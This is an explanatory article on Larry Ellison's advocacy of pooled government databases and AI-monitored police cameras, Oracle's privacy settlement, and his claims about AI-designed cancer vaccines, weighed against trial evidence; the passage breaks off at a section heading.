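# Larry Ellison on AI surveillance, AI medicine and Oracle's spending on AI data centers

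## Ellison, Oracle and the case for central databases before 2024

Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, an American company best known for software that stores and searches large collections of records. He was chief executive until Safra Catz took over in 2014, and is still executive chair and chief technology officer, according to the company's annual proxy statement (Oracle, 2025). Two chief executives, Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia, run the company day to day, as Oracle announced when Catz became executive vice chair of the board.

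Ellison also owns a large share of Oracle. CapEdge's *Oracle Corporation Insider Ownership*, a table compiled from securities filings, lists his holding in July 2025 as 1,158,232,353 shares, or 40.3% of the total. The vice chairman, Jeffrey Henley, is next on the list, with about 1.2 million. Oracle's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives 2.88 billion shares outstanding in June 2026, so Ellison's stake is still about 40% unless he has bought or sold heavily since July 2025.

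In September 2024 Ellison told financial analysts that AI would go through footage from cameras on police officers, cars and front doors, and that citizens would be "on their best behavior" as a result (Ma, 2025, *Larry Ellison once predicted 'citizens will be on their best behavior'*). In 2025 he urged countries to bring their scattered records into one system that AI can use. He had made similar arguments since 2001, saying that the government should be able to look up what it knows about a person in one place, and that people who worry about this have already lost most of their privacy.

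### What Oracle sells, and why pooled records are good for it

A database is a program that keeps records in order and lets thousands of people look them up and change them at once. Banks use Oracle's database to run online accounts and airlines use it to run reservations, according to CBS News' *Oracle CEO Larry Ellison*. Oracle also sells business software that runs on the database, and has described using AI in these programs to automate loan applications and payments between insurers and doctors. It is also a cloud provider, renting out computing power and storage in data centers it owns or leases. Oracle entered electronic health records, the medical histories that hospitals and health services keep as computer data, by buying Cerner, and now sells these systems under the name Oracle Health.

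If ten government agencies each keep their own files in software from different suppliers, merging the files means buying one very large database, matching records that spell the same person's name differently, retraining staff and running the system for decades. The more agencies depend on it, the harder it gets to change supplier. A company could give away the database and still profit from the rest of the work. Oracle could earn even more from hospitals, since it can supply the records system, the database underneath and the rented computers that both run on. Ellison has therefore had a commercial interest in pooling records for as long as he has recommended it, though that doesn't settle whether the recommendation was a good one.

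### The identity card and the "single national file"

Oracle grew out of intelligence work. Ellison told an audience at the company's OpenWorld trade show that it was named after a project he had worked on for the Central Intelligence Agency, "our very first customer", Bartholomew reports in *Oracle Gives 'Unbreakable' Database To Feds*.

On September 21, 2001, ten days after the attacks on the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, Ellison used an interview on the San Francisco television station KPIX to call for a national identity card with a photograph and a digitized thumbprint. McCullagh (2001), in *Oracle's Larry Ellison urges national ID card for Americans*, relayed the San Jose Mercury News's quotations from the interview. Ellison imagined walking into an airport, putting the card in a reader and pressing his thumb down so that the system could confirm his identity. He said this would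 require "a database behind that" and that Oracle would provide the software "absolutely free". Fixmer (2001), in *True Colors*, reported that Ellison said he made the software free to avoid appearing to profit from the war on terrorism.

Ellison never made his full case in the television interview, but it can be pieced together from what he said then and later. First, airports need to confirm passengers' identities, which a thumbprint can do. Second, a confirmed name is of little use unless someone can look up what the government knows about that person, and that information is spread across many separate files, so threats are missed. "We have too many databases," he says in a recording on EPIC's *National ID at the Crossroads*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington privacy group. In a Wall Street Journal article of October 8, 2001, he asked for a "single national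 file", a phrase that Jewish World Review's *A National I.D. Card?* criticized.

Finally, Ellison argued that people would not give up much. Jewish World Review quoted him as calling the privacy they feared losing "largely an illusion". He told Oracle's employees that Americans had guarded themselves so well against their government that they had "made it impossible for our government to protect us", according to the Los Angeles Times' *National ID Card System Failing to Attract Supporters*.

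John Moore, who worked on electronic government at the federal General Services Administration, told Fixmer that identification and authorization are separate problems. A card that stores a thumbprint can prove that the man at the gate is John Smith without a central file, so Donna Farmer, who headed a smart-card trade association, wondered whether anyone would need Oracle's software. But whether John Smith should board the plane depends on information that changes daily, and Moore thought the card would have to connect to linked, regularly updated databases to provide it. Those databases would supply any security the scheme offered beyond a better driver's license, and they would also create most of the risk to privacy.

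### Objections, and what became of the offer

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) mentioned Ellison's offer in a list of five reasons to reject a national identity card. The first was that the card would not have stopped the hijackers, many of whom reportedly carried identification and had entered the country legally. A thumbprint would also prove little if a terrorist had obtained the card with a false birth certificate, because the card would link the terrorist's print to a false name.

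Supporters answered part of this by arguing that some of the hijackers were in the country illegally, and that with linked databases the airlines could have checked passenger lists against watchlists. Stephen Horn, the Republican who chaired a House hearing on the subject on November 16, 2001, summarized this argument in his opening statement, printed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Does America Need a National Identifier?* (2002). The argument seems right, but it supports connecting the watchlists to the airlines, which is a much smaller project than creating a file on every American.

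The ACLU's other objections were about what would happen once such a file existed. Congress had created Social Security numbers to run a pension program, and over fifty years their use had spread to nearly everything else. The ACLU expected the same here. Police would ask for access, then employers, landlords and credit agencies, and someone could lose a job because of an error in the file. The ACLU also expected officials to demand the card mostly from people who looked or sounded foreign. It had some evidence for this, because federal auditors had found almost 20% of employers discriminating after Congress required them in 1986 to check workers' immigration status.

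A large police database already existed, the FBI-run National Crime Information Center, and the Los Angeles Times reported that about 500,000 officials could use it. A 1993 study by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found hundreds of cases of misuse. Operators had sold information to private detectives, and in one case a former law enforcement officer used the data to find and kill his girlfriend.

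Other critics attacked Ellison's motives. The Register's *Make ID cards compulsory, urges Oracle boss* (2001) described the offer as a way to create a new market while existing ones were soft, with consulting and later applications to follow. EPIC (2001) noted that Ellison and Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems, who had backed a card built on Sun's technology, both had an economic interest in such systems. On the right, FreedomWorks' *National IDiocy* called the proposal an apparent scheme to win a contract worth tens of billions of dollars. Jewish World Review's columnist was willing to accept the card but not to let Ellison run it, because newspapers had revealed in June 2000 that Oracle had hired private detectives to spy on Microsoft.

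Giving the software away only partly answered the charge of profiteering, because it did not address profits from consulting and later sales. Ellison's reply that privacy is an illusion is weaker than it sounds. A card company that knows what a customer buys can refuse them credit, but a government with the same record can also stop them at an airport or arrest them. The ACLU was worried about this added power.

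For a few weeks the idea seemed to have a chance. *Bad Oracle* (Miller and Ponnuru, 2001) reported that Ellison met Attorney General John Ashcroft in mid-October and told the Mercury News that something could be running in about 90 days. Polls showed that most Americans favored a national card. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor and prominent civil libertarian, argued for a voluntary one, partly because it might reduce racial profiling. But the White House had already said that President Bush was not considering the idea, and by October 24 the Justice Department was saying it had no such plans. Senator Dianne Feinstein, whom press reports had counted as a supporter, wanted biometric cards only for noncitizens entering the country.

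Oracle sent a senior vice president, Tim Hoechst, to the November hearing. He presented what IT World Canada called a toned-down version of the plan, in which agencies could consult one another's information without necessarily sharing it. Most of the nine witnesses thought a card tied to one large government database would do more harm than good. Ellison later told the OpenWorld audience that the free software "has in fact been delivered", but Bartholomew's report of the speech names no agency that received it, and the United States never adopted the card.

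By August 2002 Ellison had dropped the idea of a new card. He now wanted to put existing forms of identification into a national database where a police agency would track "all the people that we think are bad guys", according to Techdirt's *Ellison Still Talking About National ID Database* (2002). That stated aim is narrower than keeping a file on everyone. Techdirt objected that one big database is a single point of failure.

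### "Essential": the 2013 remarks on the NSA

Ellison returned to the subject in August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had put the National Security Agency's (NSA) surveillance programs in the news. Charlie Rose asked him about the programs, and the transcript in CBS News' *Tech tycoon Larry Ellison on NSA surveillance* has the clearest version of his claim that the data is already out there. Ellison said American Express and Visa had been collecting people's financial records since long before the NSA did, and asked who had ever heard of the government misusing this information. He called the surveillance "great" and "essential" for preventing attacks like the Boston bombing earlier that year, and said voters who disliked it could replace the government.

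Rose asked where the red line was. Ellison put it at political targeting: Democrats using the data to go after Republicans, or the reverse.

Nextgov's *Larry Ellison, NSA Database Supplier, Approves of NSA Surveillance* (2013) judged his first four statements about the agency misleading or incorrect, and added that the NSA was an Oracle client, which CBS had not mentioned. Another problem with the red line is that the abuses of the FBI's crime database had nothing to do with political parties. Individual officials committed them for money or because of a grudge, and changing the government at the next election would do little about that. The database held arrest records, not card purchases, so its abuse isn't a direct answer to Ellison's question about who had misused financial data, but it is quite close to the database of "bad guys" that he had proposed in 2002.

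### Oracle's own profiles and the class action

By 2016 Oracle belonged on Ellison's list of companies that hold everybody's data. In his OpenWorld keynote that year he showed a slide claiming five billion consumer profiles, according to *Oracle claims to have dossiers on 5 billion people*, published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). ICCL had an interest in the matter because its senior fellow Johnny Ryan, the privacy advocate Michael Katz-Lacabe and the University of Maryland professor Jennifer Golbeck sued Oracle in federal court in California on August 19, 2022.

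They alleged that Oracle tracked people across the internet with cookies (small files that a website leaves in the browser), device identifiers and widgets embedded in other companies' pages, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Endorses Oracle Privacy Settlement*. They said Oracle then combined this data into "digital dossiers" for marketers without people's consent. The wiretapping claims came to depend on two kinds of data: the address of the page a visitor had just come from, and text people typed into website forms.

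Silicon UK's *Oracle To Pay $115m In Privacy Lawsuit Settlement* reported that Oracle denied wrongdoing. Oracle moved three times to dismiss all or part of the case. *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Settlement Approval* (2024), filed by the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, lists the issues these motions raised: whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue, whether they could reasonably expect privacy in this data, which state's or country's law applied, and whether the wiretapping statutes covered it.

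Oracle won much of this case. Judge Richard Seeborg found in April 2023 that he could not apply California law to European privacy claims, and the foreign plaintiff withdrew. He let the main California privacy claims go ahead, "albeit some barely". The federal wiretapping claim failed for good a year later. Federal law allows an interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong, so the plaintiffs had to show that Oracle had such a purpose. As evidence, they alleged that Ellison had admitted new Oracle technology was "scaring the lawyers". The judge did not think this was enough, according to Law360's *Katz-Lacabe et al v. Oracle America, Inc* (2022).

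The two sides agreed on terms in May 2024. Oracle would pay $115 million into a fund for US residents whose data its advertising business had collected or offered for sale since August 19, 2018. Everyone who filed a valid claim would get an equal share, and no leftover money would go back to Oracle. The company also promised to stop capturing the two disputed kinds of data, except for text that people entered on its own websites, and to audit whether its customers kept the privacy promises in their contracts.

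These promises lasted only as long as Oracle sold the products. On June 11, 2024, Catz announced that Oracle was leaving the advertising business and would end the products on September 30. She cited falling revenue; the plaintiffs' lawyers believed that their suit may have contributed. Mealey's *Final Approval Given To $115 Million Settlement Of Oracle Data Collection Suit* (2024) reported the judge's final approval, over 28 objections, on November 20.

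One objector, Sarah Feldman, appealed, arguing that class members in California and Florida had stronger claims and should get most of the fund. Three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the appeal on February 13, 2026, in *Katz-Lacabe v. Oracle America, Inc* (2026). They agreed that it was justified to settle for less than the class might have won at trial, because the claims were novel and had only just survived dismissal. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Oracle had broken the law by building the profiles.

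## September 2024: the remarks on AI cameras and the criticism

Ellison made his best-known remarks about surveillance on September 12, 2024, while the settlement over Oracle's consumer profiles was awaiting a judge's final approval. He was speaking to financial analysts in a question-and-answer session that Oracle (2024) lists at an hour and 14 minutes, the longest item on the program. The part about cameras lasts less than five minutes, judging by the clip in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*, which also includes a long transcript.

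### What Ellison said, in order

Ellison began with schools. He said Oracle could "absolutely lock down schools" by using AI cameras to spot anyone who didn't belong on campus and alert someone immediately.

Ellison then discussed police body cameras. He said Oracle's cost $70, while a normal one cost "I don't know, $7,000". Oracle's version is two lenses on a vest, connected to the officer's smartphone, and the officer can't switch it off. An officer who needs the bathroom asks Oracle for two minutes of privacy. "The truth is, we don't really turn it off," Ellison said. The camera keeps recording, but nobody can access that part without a court order. An officer having lunch with friends could get an hour on the same terms.

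The video goes back to police headquarters, where AI monitors it constantly. Ellison's example was the "terrible case in Memphis" in which five officers beat Tyre Nichols to death in January 2023. He said that couldn't happen under Oracle's system because "it'd be on TV at headquarters". AI would recognize the attack, sound an alarm and notify the chief of police.

Ellison made the famous comment in the middle of this example. He said the police would be on their best behavior because "we're constantly watching and recording ...", then said the same of everyone else: "Citizens will be on their best behavior, because we're constantly recording and reporting". He called the system "unimpeachable", mentioned that the cars have cameras too, and returned to Memphis and the supervision of officers.

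Ellison discussed drones last. He said a drone could follow a fleeing car, so police wouldn't need high-speed chases. It could also spot a forest fire and fly down to look for a person nearby, who might be an arsonist or have left a campfire burning. He closed by saying the world would be "a better place" as people exploited these opportunities, according to Interface's *AI-powered surveillance is going to keep us on our best behaviour* (2024).

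Much of this context disappeared as the quotation spread. Business Insider's *Billionaire Larry Ellison says a vast AI-fueled surveillance system can ensure* (2024), the first report, left out the sentence about the police being on their best behavior. It also put the remark about citizens after the one about supervising officers, reversing the order in 404 Media's transcript. Blaze Media's *Tech titan Larry Ellison teases AI-powered surveillance state* was also hostile, but it reported that Ellison had presented the cameras as a way to curb police brutality.

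The context explains how Ellison came to the subject, but I don't think it changes what he said about citizens. He gave no example of what they would stop doing. The one safeguard he described, the court order, protects officers on a break, and he described no similar protection for the people they film.

Most of the passage is a sales pitch, including a price, to people who estimate the value of Oracle's shares. Xataka On's *Larry Ellison Believes That ‘Big Brother’ and Mass Video Surveillance With AI* called it "obviously self-serving", since surveillance on this scale needs the storage and computing that Oracle rents out. The statements about behavior are testable predictions, while the closing line about a better world is an endorsement.

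TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* reverses Ellison's position. It calls the sentence about citizens "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy" and describes him as "clearly concerned" that new technology will make surveillance worse. He was recommending the technology, which his company was selling.

### Whether cameras improve conduct

Ellison was right that officers switch their cameras off. Interface cites a September 2023 BBC investigation that found more than 150 reports of camera misuse by police forces in England and Wales, with officers routinely switching cameras off when using force. A camera without a switch would help, although Interface points out that officers could still cover it with duct tape.

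It is less clear that recording officers makes them behave better. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reported the largest randomized test up to that time. The police department in Washington, DC, randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. The researchers compared official records of the two groups for at least seven months. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, against 14 for the others, so the department largely stuck to the assignment.

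The cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. The best estimate was that they increased the use of force by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. Complaints rose by 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, which is also compatible with no effect.

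Yokum and colleagues looked for reasons a real effect might be hidden. Officers with and without cameras answered about a third of calls together, so the cameras might have restrained both groups, but force and complaints didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have had whatever effect cameras can have, but the body cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer other cameras are around.

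Other studies have been more favorable. In earlier trials that Yokum and colleagues review, force fell at some sites and rose at others, and complaints fell in some experiments. Interface cites researchers at Queen Mary University of London who found that cameras reduced negative interactions and made police reports more accurate. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two*, an overview of the field, concludes that the accountability people expected from body cameras has "failed to materialize fully".

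Ellison could fairly reply that none of this tests his system. The officers in Washington switched their own cameras on, and departments rarely watch the footage. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police, communities and prosecutors often review less than 5% of it. An officer who expects nobody to watch the footage has little reason to act differently, but AI can review all of it.

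### Trials of AI review

Researchers have now run randomized trials of this idea using Truleo, a product that rates how professionally officers speak, based on automatic transcripts of body-camera recordings. It flags swearing and abuse and gives credit for behavior such as explaining the reason for a traffic stop, according to *Human reviewers can’t keep up with police bodycam videos*, an NPR story republished by the Alabama station WBHM.

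Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, tested Truleo's review of body-camera recordings at two agencies and called the results "mixed but positive". Unprofessional conduct fell at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, which was under a consent decree (a court-enforced reform agreement). Profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language dropped by 57% among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. At the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina, highly professional encounters nearly doubled among the deputies whose recordings Truleo reviewed, but the rate of unprofessional conduct didn't change.

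Arizona State University ran a trial in two smaller departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, and the results were weaker. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, the paper on that trial, reports that officers under AI review earned more "high professionalism" ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the departments, but those results were sensitive to a correction for the greater risk of chance findings when many outcomes are tested.

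I think these trials are decent evidence that officers speak more politely when they know software is checking everything they say, but weaker evidence about violence. The professionalism ratings come from that same software, and officers are trying to raise them. Ian Adams told NPR that an officer who uses more than 25 words to explain something gets points for professionalism, and that some officers admitted adjusting their speech to suit the scoring. Adams wasn't sure how much this matters, and I'm not either, since a driver who gets a full explanation is better off whatever the officer's motive was.

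Truleo also reviews recordings after the event, whereas Ellison promised that a fatal beating "can't happen". Some of the officers who beat Nichols were wearing body cameras, so being recorded had not stopped them. To prevent such a beating, the AI in Ellison's system would have to recognize the attack as it happened, and someone would have to reach the officers in time.

The evidence on citizens is much thinner. Patterson's *Is There a Civilizing Effect on Citizens?* examined 166 encounters with police in Tempe, Arizona. A body camera can calm someone down only if it is recording and the person knows about it, is in a mental state to respond, and is behaving badly enough to need calming. All of these conditions held in two encounters (1.2%). Usually the person either didn't know about the camera or wasn't causing trouble. The Washington trial found no significant change in arrests for disorderly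 conduct. Neither study covers the doorbell and car cameras that Business Insider listed as part of Ellison's vision, and people might respond differently to being filmed everywhere.

### How many of the alarms would be real

Most of the alarms in Ellison's system could be false even if the software were very accurate, because the events it looks for are rare. In a hypothetical example, a large police force has 10,000 encounters with the public in a day, and in 5 of them an officer does something the chief needs to know about at once. If the software detects 90% of these incidents and wrongly flags 1% of the other encounters, the chief gets 4 or 5 true alarms and about 100 false ones.

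Only about one alarm in 23 is real, and a chief who gets more than 100 a day will probably start ignoring them. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,200 harmless encounters. The same software would still be useful for checking recordings the next day, because a few people can watch 105 clips much more easily than 10,000.

The real false-alarm rate may be higher than 1%. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, used language models to sort recordings of New York police encounters. The models distinguished stops that legally require reasonable suspicion from lower-level encounters with about 72% to 91% accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*. Accuracy isn't the same as a false-alarm rate,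 and recognizing a beating may well be easier than making a legal distinction from a transcript. Newer models may also do better.

Voigt and colleagues also found that with the models' help, reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented stops while watching a quarter of the usual footage. A random quarter of the footage would contain about a quarter of the stops, so the software at least doubled what reviewers found in the same time. The researchers see the software as a tool for human reviewers, a more modest role than the one Ellison described.

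### The critics and the best replies

404 Media mainly objected that everything Ellison proposed already existed in some form and had not worked as promised. Schools had bought AI weapon detectors that mistook notebooks for weapons and missed real weapons. Facial recognition had misidentified Black men. Police had sent drones to look at homeless encampments, house parties and someone "bouncing a ball against a garage".

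These are good reasons to distrust the word "unimpeachable". But 404 Media also objects that AI supervision hasn't produced a "crimeless utopia", a standard no police technology could meet. A tool that makes mistakes can still do more good than harm, and the trials in Aurora and Richland County suggest that AI review sometimes helps. Ellison's defenders would still need evidence for each of the other tools, since more polite traffic stops don't show whether weapon detectors work.

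404 Media also objected that Oracle, rather than a public police department, would hold and analyze the footage. A cloud provider can store files while the customer decides who sees them, and a contract could give a police department that control. But Ellison said "we won't listen in, unless there's a court order", which suggests that Oracle would be able to listen. It would be reasonable to require Oracle to specify who can access which footage before any city signs a contract. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of such products and democratic authorization before police use them.

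Philip Lukens, a former police chief of Alliance, Nebraska, was more sympathetic to Ellison's remarks. In Police1's *AI in policing*, he agreed that more data makes AI more useful to police and that automating paperwork frees officers to deal with people. He also agreed that drones can get to a scene faster than cars, though officers still have to follow.

He objected first that officers would have no reasonable expectation of privacy if a camera recorded their bathroom breaks, and he worried that some unions might not know. Many departments also let members of the public ask an officer to stop recording, and those people would be misled if the camera kept recording. The best answer to this is that no one can access the recording without a court order. But the recording still exists, and someone may one day persuade a judge to open it. A department that wanted the system would do better to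 tell everyone plainly that the cameras never stop recording.

Seattle's police union learned from press reports in early 2023 that the police department was trying Truleo. "They were indeed spying on us," the union's president, Mike Solan, told NPR. The department canceled the contract. Solan said he wasn't against the software itself, but that the union should negotiate how the department used it.

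Lukens also warned about constitutional limits, but he misstated the outcome of a case he cited, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, which concerned planes that photographed people's movements across Baltimore. He wrote that a federal appeals court had found no violation of the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. A panel of the court did rule that way, but the full court reversed the ruling in 2021. It held that the stored images let police reconstruct where people had been over several days, and that police needed a warrant to use them that way. The decision binds only one group of states and doesn't ban body cameras. But if a city stored video from every officer, police car and drone, and let AI search all of it, its police could trace people in much the same way.

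Finally, Lukens feared a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful behavior because they know or fear that they are being watched. This is a problem for Ellison's argument, because if constant recording is strong enough to put citizens on their best behavior, it will probably also affect people who are doing nothing wrong, such as someone deciding whether to go to a protest. Many critics also say that cameras don't change behavior, which seems to contradict the fear of a chilling effect. I think both can be true, because someone deciding whether to attend a protest has time to consider the cameras, while a man in a fight with a police officer isn't thinking about them.

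In the Fortune article *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, Hetzner (2024) wrote that Ellison's world sounded "eerily similar" to China's social credit system, which Hetzner described as a network of cameras with facial recognition. This confuses social credit with China's enormous camera network. Social credit consists mostly of records and blacklists, for example of people who ignore court judgments. Ellison's defenders could add that he wanted to watch the police as closely as the public, and that Americans can sue their government and vote it out. Those protections matter a lot, but they come from American law and politics, and Oracle could sell the same cameras to the government of a country that lacks them.

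Hetzner's stronger point was that police body cameras hadn't prevented misconduct in Miami days before Ellison spoke. Officers there had stopped the football player Tyreek Hill for speeding, and one of them used excessive force although his colleagues' cameras were recording. The department later suspended the officer because of that footage.

Fortune asked Oracle to clarify what Ellison had meant, and the company did not respond.

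### Who uses Oracle's police products

Oracle was already selling products similar to the cameras Ellison described. In 2022 it launched a set of public-safety products that included body cameras, dispatch and records software, and a camera bar for the roof of a police car. The bar reads license plates and gives a 300-degree view, and everyone supporting an incident can watch the video live. IoT Practitioner's *How real-time communications improve public safety outcomes and police transparency* advertises a talk by an Oracle vice president, Sean McCarthy, on school safety and on combining drone feeds, body cameras and security cameras, which covers most of Ellison's list.

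Agencies in California, Colorado, Minnesota and Texas have chosen the products, according to ERP Today's *US law enforcement leverages Oracle Public Safety Services*. Some of the agencies Oracle has publicized are small. In Wright County, Minnesota, 70% of the sheriff's 176 sworn staff were using the wearable system when Oracle announced the deal, and the rest were due to follow within two weeks, Baystreet.ca's *Oracle Makes Inroads in Minnesota Sheriffs Officer* reported. Archuleta County, in rural Colorado, has also bought Oracle's technology to connect five police, fire and medical organizations that had relied on radio. In June 2025 Texas signed a contract that makes it easy for any eligible public body in the state to buy the products, Oracle (2025) announced, but that doesn't show how many have bought them.

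Oracle's staff also describe the camera in milder terms than Ellison did. In Police1's *Up close inside Oracle’s connected bodycam built for today’s officers*, a product manager explains that when a deputy finishes a call, the video is already in the cloud and attached to that incident, which is useful in a county where the office may be an hour's drive away. This sounds more like filing evidence for each call than recording constantly.

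### The quotation and TikTok

The remarks came back into the news a year later. On September 25, 2025, President Trump signed an order clearing the way for TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the video app's US business. Oracle was expected to be one of the buyers and to oversee the app's security and the algorithm that chooses what each user sees. Trump said Oracle and Ellison would have a "big" role. Three days later, Ma quoted the sentence about citizens in a Fortune article about this news and wrote that it had gained "fresh relevance". Oracle didn't immediately respond to that article either.

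Ellison had been talking about police video, and the TikTok deal had nothing to do with policing, so the two are less closely connected than they seem. But an app like TikTok collects data on what its users watch, which reveals a great deal about them. The company that looks after that data has something much closer to the consumer profiles in the class action than to body camera footage.

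## 2025 and 2026: AI medicine and national health data

On January 21, 2025, four months after his remarks on cameras, Ellison joined President Trump at the White House for the launch of Stargate, a project by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI data centers in the United States. He said one of the most exciting things Oracle was working on with its partners' tools was "our cancer vaccine". AI would detect a dangerous cancer from a simple blood test, he said, and doctors would then sequence the tumor's genes and design a vaccine for that patient. Fox Business' *Trump's AI deal fueling early cancer detection* (2025) quoted him as saying of the vaccine, "you can make that robotically again using AI in about 48 hours".

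Ellison gave no date and called all this "the promise of the future", so he was making a forecast, not describing a product. But he was clear that the 48 hours referred to making the vaccine and having it available, which is much harder than designing it.

### Finding cancer in a blood test

Tumors shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and the chemical tags on that DNA form different patterns in cancer cells than in healthy ones. Galleri, a test from the American company Grail, detects these patterns and predicts which organ the cancer started in. It is the first multi-cancer test to go through a randomized trial, and it is a good proxy for the test Ellison described.

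The trial enrolled 142,942 people in Britain who had no symptoms, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. One group got the test every year for three years on top of the usual screening, and the other got only the usual screening. The trial missed its main goal, which was for fewer people in the tested group to be diagnosed late, at stage 3 or 4.

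The detailed results were more encouraging. Among 12 cancers that doctors often find late, stage 4 diagnoses were 9% lower in the first round of testing, 22% lower in the second and 26% lower in the third, according to NHS-Galleri, the trial's website. Stage 3 diagnoses rose, especially in the first round, which cancelled out the fall in stage 4 diagnoses. Perhaps the test caught cancers at stage 3 that would otherwise have reached stage 4. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research in London called that explanation "entirely speculative" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, and said chance could still account for some of the results.

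Nitzan Rosenfeld, who directs the Barts Cancer Institute, gave the test's accuracy in the same collection of comments. The test caught 30.7% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of the blood sample. It gave a false alarm to about 0.45% of people without cancer, and 52% of people with a positive result had cancer. At those rates, of every 10,000 people tested, about 48 would get a correct warning, 44 would get a false one, and 108 would have a cancer that the test misses. The ratio of true to false alarms is far better than in most screening, but a clear result offers little reassurance.

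Nobody knows yet whether the test saves lives. Doctors diagnosed 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the other, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier also makes a patient appear to survive longer even if treatment changes nothing, because survival is counted from diagnosis. Rosenfeld said only a trial that counts deaths could show whether the test saves lives, that it would take close to two decades, and that the technology would probably be obsolete by the end.

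### Where the weeks go

After a positive blood test, doctors still have to find the tumor with scans and take a piece of it for sequencing. A laboratory then reads the genes of the tumor and of the patient's healthy cells, and software compares them to list the mutations. Most mutations are useless as targets, so the software has to predict which ones produce protein fragments, called neoantigens, that the patient's immune cells can recognize, and then choose a set of them. The vaccine is a strand of mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. The patient's cells use it to make the chosen fragments, and the immune system learns to attack them.

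Choosing the targets and writing the mRNA sequence are computing tasks, so AI could plausibly do both within Ellison's 48 hours once the sequencing data is available.

A factory then has to make a tiny batch of the vaccine for one patient, purify it, test it, and track it so that the right person gets it. A standard sterility test takes 14 days because microbes need time to grow in a sample. More computing power can't speed up that growth, although faster tests exist. Moderna, whose vaccine with Merck is the furthest along, now needs about six weeks from collecting the patient's sample to giving the first dose, according to BioSpace's *Companies Confront Challenge of Making Bespoke mRNA Therapies Fast*. In 2019 it needed 50 to 60 days. Moderna already uses AI in this process, including to schedule batches.

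Others are slower. *Individualized mRNA vaccines evoke durable T cell immunity in adjuvant TNBC*, a study of 14 women with breast cancer, gives an average of 69 days from receiving the sample to releasing the vaccine, with a range of 34 to 125. Those researchers weren't trying to be fast. But Amy Walker, who runs the synthetic DNA maker 4basebio, told PharmaVoice in September 2026 that the industry's "collective ambition" is still only six to eight weeks from biopsy to dose. Ellison's figure is about a twentieth of the best current time.

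Cutting the wait for a vaccine to two days would greatly help patients. Moderna didn't test its vaccine in patients whose melanoma had spread until it could reliably deliver within six weeks, because their disease moves quickly. But Özlem Türeci, chief medical officer of the vaccine maker BioNTech, told investors that an effective immune response takes six to eight weeks after the injection. A patient today therefore waits 12 to 14 weeks from sample to protection, and would still wait six to eight weeks with a 48-hour vaccine.

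### Whether the vaccines work

Events have supported Ellison on this point more than many people expected in January 2025. In August 2026, Moderna and Merck's vaccine, intismeran, became the first personalized mRNA cancer vaccine to succeed in a phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval.

Steinzor (2026) reported the full results in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*. Surgeons had removed all visible melanoma from 1,137 patients. Two thirds then got up to nine doses of the vaccine along with Keytruda, a drug that stops tumors from evading the immune system. The rest got Keytruda and a placebo. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the placebo group, or about one more for every eight people vaccinated. Serious side effects occurred in 14.2% of the vaccine group and 13.4%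 of the placebo group.

For the first six months, the risk of recurrence or death was almost identical in the groups with and without the vaccine. After patients had finished the doses, the vaccine lowered that risk by 58%. The trial hasn't run long enough to show whether vaccinated patients live longer.

Melanoma is also a favorable case because its many mutations give a vaccine plenty of targets. Nine days after Merck and Moderna announced their success, BioNTech and Genentech stopped a trial of a similar vaccine for colorectal cancer, which has fewer targets, because the trial was unlikely to show a benefit. That vaccine was given without a partner drug, so the type of tumor may not be the only reason for the result. Trung Huynh, an analyst at RBC, said the melanoma data made him less optimistic about other cancers, since "melanoma was supposed to be the best case", according to KSL's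 *Merck/Moderna cancer vaccine cuts melanoma death or recurrence risk by 42%*, a Reuters report. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, expects his company's vaccine to help wherever Keytruda does and to launch in 2027.

Regulators judge the process for making such a vaccine, so a company doesn't have to run a new trial for each patient. That helps Ellison's case, but each type of cancer still needs its own trial, and faster manufacturing doesn't shorten those trials.

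### The reaction, and the politics of mRNA

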